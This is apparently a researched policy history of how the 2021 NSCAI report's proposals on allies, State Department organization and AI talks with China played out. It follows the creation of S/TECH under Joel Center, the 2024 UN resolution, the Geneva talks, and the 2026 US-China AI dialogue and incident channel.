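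Some of the institutes' other requests went further than the commissioners would accept. The institutes wanted a presidential order on autonomous weapons that would also have told the State Department to study the effects of international regulation, including a ban. Chapter 4 proposes neither the order nor the study, and the commissioners rejected a ban. The institutes also asked the Pentagon to test for unlikely failures with catastrophic results, and to allow expedited reviews only in highly unusual circumstances. The summary of chapter 7 partly meets these requests with "aggressive stress testing" and a review mechanism for high-risk systems, but it sets no such limit on expedited reviews.

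Finally, the institutes wanted government forecasters to pay particular attention to artificial general intelligence because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty." Neither chapter 4 nor the summary of chapter 7 mentions artificial general intelligence. The dangers they describe come from systems that malfunction or that people attack, misuse or misunderstand.

### Allies and the State Department

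NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order* summarizes chapter 15, which contains the report's proposals for allies. The commissioners wanted an Emerging Technology Coalition of "like-minded" countries, which could start at a summit of democracies or on its own. Its members would coordinate technical standards, joint research, data sharing, training, export controls and the defense of human rights against censorship and surveillance. They would also launch an International Digital Democracy Initiative to help other countries buy digital infrastructure from suppliers outside China. In October 2020, NSCAI had described a looser "Coalition of Coalitions" that would work through several efforts at once.

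The State Department was to lead this work, but the commissioners did not think it was ready. It had "no clear lead" for emerging technology, and allies were unsure which senior official to approach about AI, 5G or quantum computing. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund a redesign of the department's structure and culture for great power competition. In July 2020 they had recommended a bureau for cyberspace security and emerging technologies. The Trump administration approved one in January 2021, and Antony Blinken, the new secretary of state, was reviewing the plan when the final report came out, according to *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau* (Bugos, 2021).

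Thompson and Bate (2021), in *The Right Way to Structure Cyber Diplomacy*, agreed that the department needed clearer leadership but opposed a single technology bureau and wanted one for cyberspace alone. Both had worked for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, another advisory body, which had its own plan for a cyber bureau. They argued that the United States already had a settled cyber policy and needed people to carry it out, but had not yet decided its policy on emerging technologies. They wanted to leave those technologies with the bureaus that already had the expertise. They also advised against designing a cyber bureau around competition with China, because the main threats might be different in a few decades.

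The department ended up somewhere between the two positions. It opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor, and a separate office for emerging technology, S/TECH, in January 2023. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) reported that the department has since put cyberattacks, space security and the misuse of AI under one bureau. The administration was also sympathetic to the proposed coalition. At a summit the commission held in July 2021, Blinken said the administration wanted networks of technology partnerships with other democracies, AIP reported. That sounds closer to the commission's earlier "Coalition of Coalitions" than to a single new body.

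### Competing and cooperating at once

The commissioners thought the United States could both compete and cooperate with China. In chapter 9, NSCAI lists "the principles for continued cooperation with competitors" as one of two prerequisites for winning the AI competition. They were right about accidents that would hurt both countries. For example, the United States can try to build better drones than China and still want an agreed procedure for when an American drone collides with a Chinese one.

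The commissioners' demand for speed is hard to reconcile with cooperation on risk. In chapter 4, they warned that military competition could push states to field untested systems and to choose designs that react too quickly for humans to supervise. They expected this mainly from Russia and China, but they also wanted the American military to be ready for AI-enabled war by 2025, which would add to the pressure on both countries. They answered that the United States would test its weapons properly, although they acknowledged in chapter 7 that it did not yet know how.

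The commissioners also expected China to break its promises, which would undermine some of their proposals more than others. Each side could see whether the other's drones were following an incidents agreement, but not whether the other had installed escalation tripwires, because those would be in code that no government would open to inspectors. Beijing would also be negotiating with a government that was trying to keep China's chip industry two generations behind, even if the security talks were held separately.

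The commissioners came closest to a general rule in an endnote about sharing technology. In the 1970s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for Permissive Action Links, which prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. The commissioners were willing to consider sharing something similar for AI, but doubted that any technology could reduce the risk of accidental escalation without also making the weapon much more effective. That standard would rule out sharing most research on reliable AI, because a weapon is more effective when it identifies targets correctly and does what its operators intend. American diplomats could therefore offer China rules and explanations of doctrine, but very little of the safety research that chapter 7 called for.

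## 2021 to 2026: from the report to the State Department

Center held two jobs between the end of the commission and the opening of S/TECH in January 2023, though their exact dates are hard to establish. He served on the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house strategy group, where he helped develop the department's "cyberspace and emerging technology strategic framework," according to his Sunnylands biography. He was also a senior advisor at SCSP, Eric Schmidt's successor to the commission. He most likely worked at Policy Planning first, in 2021, and then at SCSP. The biography seems to list his government posts from latest to earliest, with Policy Planning ahead of the commission, and it describes SCSP as his most recent job outside government.

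If that is right, Center was in the department around the time Secretary of State Antony Blinken was deciding how to organize technology diplomacy. In October 2021, Blinken announced a cyber bureau and a separate office for emerging technology. Center later ran the emerging technology office and may have helped design it, but the dates are too imprecise to be sure.

### SCSP's foreign policy chapter

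SCSP's *Remaking U.S. Global Leadership in the Age of Technology Competition*, a chapter of a longer report, is a good guide to how the commission's successors saw diplomacy in 2022. It does not name Center, so it is evidence of the thinking around him rather than his own.

SCSP set the United States four goals for the middle of the decade: to promote digital freedom, build secure digital infrastructure abroad, win over "swing states" that did not want to depend on either American or Chinese technology, and establish a new relationship with China. It wanted a "DemTech Alliance" of leading democracies and a bank to pool allied money for digital infrastructure. Where no American company led a market, it wanted the United States to prefer an allied company to a Chinese one. It also wanted to reform the foreign policy agencies on the scale of the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which had made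 the armed services work together.

Much of this extends the 2021 report, but the advice on persuading other countries is different. The commissioners had presented a contest of values. SCSP recommended "toning down the rhetoric around 'democracy'" because colonial history had tainted it in much of the world, and because many countries traded more with China than with any other country. It advised Americans to offer practical alternatives to Chinese technology instead. Center and Bates had made a related point about third countries in 2019. SCSP did not follow its own advice very closely, since the chapter begins by describing a struggle between open, democratic societies and closed, authoritarian systems.

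SCSP also expected less from China than the commissioners had. The commissioners had proposed joint work on problems such as climate change. SCSP assumed that the two countries would keep cutting their technological ties, and it wanted talks mainly to prevent miscalculation, so that each side would at least know the other's "rules and red lines". It conceded that China had used earlier dialogues "for political gain", but pointed out that Cold War arms treaties took years or decades and that governments had regularly used those negotiations for other purposes too. This is a fair defense of talks that produce nothing at first, but it is hard to disprove because any number of fruitless meetings would be consistent with it.

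### S/TECH

S/TECH opened on 3 January 2023. The State Department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) named Center deputy envoy, with the job of building the office, and named no special envoy above him. According to FedScoop's *State Department launches special envoy focused on diplomacy and emerging tech*, he reported to Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman through Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy. The office's work included AI, biotechnology, advanced computing and quantum technology. Center was still deputy envoy in February 2024 and was acting special envoy by May.

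The mission statement in the State Department's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* put competition first. S/TECH was to ensure that the United States had an international strategy that "furthers its competitive advantages" in these technologies, and to serve as the department's "focal point for strategic competition and for cooperation with allies and ...". The commissioners had seen allies in much the same way, but they had also proposed talks with Beijing, which the mission statement does not mention.

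The new office only partly fixed the lack of clear leadership that the commissioners had complained about. Fick now oversaw both S/TECH and the cyber bureau, so allies had one senior official to approach, but below him the two organizations shared responsibility for AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Daniel Remler, a policy advisor, led AI policy at S/TECH and cowrote the department's first technology diplomacy strategy, according to CNAS (2025).

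Fick's *Statement for the Record* (2023) described the work of both organizations to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 November 2023. He said that in geopolitical competition "tech is the game", and that GDP and military capacity increasingly depended on a country's ability to innovate. The commissioners had argued much the same. Most of the AI diplomacy he described was with friendly governments. The G7 had just released a code of conduct for AI developers, which drew heavily on voluntary commitments by American companies, and the State Department was working on shared approaches with the European Union.

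Fick also mentioned $15 million for using AI to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals for reducing poverty and improving health, education and the environment. He warned of "adversaries and competitors" with a very different view of technology, but he did not name China or propose talking to it. On the same day, President Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco, where they agreed that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI.

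### "A global conversation"

Center made his clearest public statements on AI risk at an event hosted by *Foreign Policy* magazine in February 2024. "AI safety and risk, this truly needs to be a global conversation," he said, as quoted in Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with 'every country around the world'*. He included China, despite its sanctions and political tensions with the United States. He said that Chinese-backed companies were developing powerful AI systems, and that the United States, China and everyone else had a common interest in "a shared sense and framework for how to manage the risks".

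Center thought governments had moved quickly toward "something like an emerging global consensus", at least at the "architectural level". But he acknowledged a "real diversity of views" on how to balance risk and opportunity, and he expected countries to end up with different laws. He seems to have wanted governments to agree on how to think about the risks and then set their own rules, a modest aim that Beijing could share without giving anything up.

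Center's remarks went further than the 2021 report in treating the risks of powerful AI systems in general, not mainly those of weapons, as something to discuss with Beijing. Since the report, ChatGPT had come out, and China had joined the United States at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Center was speaking for the administration, so his remarks are better evidence of its policy than of a change in his own views.

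### The UN resolution

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that the United States had proposed. More than 120 countries, including China, cosponsored it, and it passed without a vote. The resolution asks governments to develop rules for AI, encourage developers to test for risks before releasing a system, and help poorer countries get access to the technology. It also calls on governments to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. It is not binding and does not cover military AI.

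Those two limits probably explain much of the support. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, called the resolution a "landmark". It added that neither the resolution nor the recent international summits had brought governments meaningfully closer to binding agreements, especially on military AI.

Center's documented part is small. In February he confirmed that the United States was taking part in the effort and said the resolution would help bring more countries into the discussion of AI standards. Nextgov does not describe him as a drafter or negotiator, and Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, introduced the text in the Assembly. S/TECH may well have worked on the resolution, since Fick had listed the UN among the places where the State Department was seeking commitments on AI.

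The resolution is closer to SCSP's advice on swing states than to the coalition of democracies that the commissioners proposed. Any country could support it, and it presented AI mainly as a means of development.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House had said beforehand that the two sides would "exchange views" on how each understood the risks of advanced AI and was trying to address them, but it had not promised negotiations.

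Center led the American delegation with Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. They brought officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its main economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, who ran the ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The Americans had put two technology officials in charge, while the Chinese had chosen a specialist in relations with the United States, which may mean that Beijing saw the meeting largely as part of that relationship.

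The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive". The American delegation argued, much as the UN resolution had, that AI has to be safe, secure and trustworthy for countries to benefit from it. It wanted to keep building a global consensus on that basis, and it "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The White House did not say which misuse it meant. It could have meant surveillance, given how much the commissioners had written about it, or cyberattacks.

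The White House also said that open lines of communication on AI risk were "an important part of responsibly managing competition". The Biden administration often described its China policy in these terms, so the phrase cannot be traced to Center. It does explain how the same officials could discuss AI safety with China while restricting its access to chips. On this view, the talks were meant to keep the rivalry under control, and the United States could hold them without competing any less.

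The Chinese account gives more space to global governance. China wanted the UN to play the leading role and said it was willing to work with other countries, including the United States, on a widely accepted framework. It also took a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI, which RSIS read as a reference to the Commerce Department's export controls. Both sides recognized that AI brings risks as well as opportunities and reaffirmed what their leaders had agreed in California. They announced no agreement and no date for a second meeting.

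Geopolitechs described the meeting's result as "very limited consensus". RSIS was more positive, noting that neither government had expected a tangible outcome and that the meeting set a precedent at a tense time. The value of that precedent depended on further talks, which the two governments did not resume for two years.

The meeting combined parts of the two forums the commissioners proposed in 2021. It was closer to their Comprehensive Science and Technology Dialogue, because the State Department helped lead it, civilian agencies attended, and each side could complain about the other's conduct. But it had no joint projects or regular schedule, and it covered only AI. Its emphasis on risk was closer to that of the Strategic Security Dialogue, but neither government listed defense officials in its delegation. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*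 describes the meeting as "focused on AI military applications". Neither government's account supports this, and the makeup of the delegations makes it unlikely.

China raised its complaint about export controls in the same meeting as AI safety, and the commissioners had hoped to avoid this kind of mixing by having two forums. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed because of unrelated issues. A second forum might not have prevented this, since Beijing could have complained about chips there too.

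But the commissioners were right to see promise in unofficial meetings. According to Tech Policy Press, a series that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had run since 2019 helped prepare for the Geneva talks.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The commissioners had proposed seeking the nuclear commitment from China.

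The short statement did not define human control or provide any way to verify it. It also did not include Russia, although the commissioners had wanted Russia to commit as well.

No source gives Center a role in the statement. The United States had made its own commitment in 2022, and in early May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match it. RSIS then suggested nuclear control as a subject for the next round of AI talks. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with producing a later agreement, presumably this statement. The dialogue may have helped by getting officials used to discussing AI with each other, but neither government's account of it mentioned nuclear weapons.

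### After January 2025

S/TECH closed at some point in 2025, and by December CNAS was calling it the "former" office. Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, reported that the State Department had gone through a major reorganization, which split the cyber bureau into three and cut its staff. S/TECH probably closed during this reorganization, though Matishak does not mention it.

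Fick's old post stayed vacant from the start of the second Trump administration until the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady in August 2026. When asked at his April hearing whether the United States should send advanced chips to China, which had been a central question for the commissioners, Cassady said he did not yet have "a strong point of view."

Center's career is hard to follow after January 2025. Sunnylands still describes him as acting special envoy, and there is no sign of a newer post or any publication since then. He does not appear in reports of the 2026 talks with China, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played a leading role.

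Those talks began with President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13 to 15 May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent called the coming discussion of "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to aisafetychina. In remarks reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about keeping AI under control, but also that AI was "mostly a great thing" and that America was "leading China by a lot" in the race.

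The governments released few details over the summer. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April, had shown unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks and raised concern in both countries. Chow quoted Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, who argued that talks let Washington see where Chinese AI was succeeding and failing. Without them, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument might persuade Americans who distrust dialogue, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

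By September the American aims were more specific. The United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, which had been China's main complaint in Geneva, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

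Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI".

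The incident channel is more practical than anything that came out of Geneva because it would let officials reach each other when something goes wrong. Its usefulness will depend on what the two governments count as an incident and how soon they report one. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, called the Chinese statement "light on details". It is unclear whether the memorandum will cover military AI.

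The AI dialogue is less insulated than the talks the commissioners had wanted. It grew out of trade negotiations, and the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, so a new tariff dispute could easily interrupt it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had said the dialogue would meet by November. It is unclear whether it did. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a public discussion for 23 November on how the two governments were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel.
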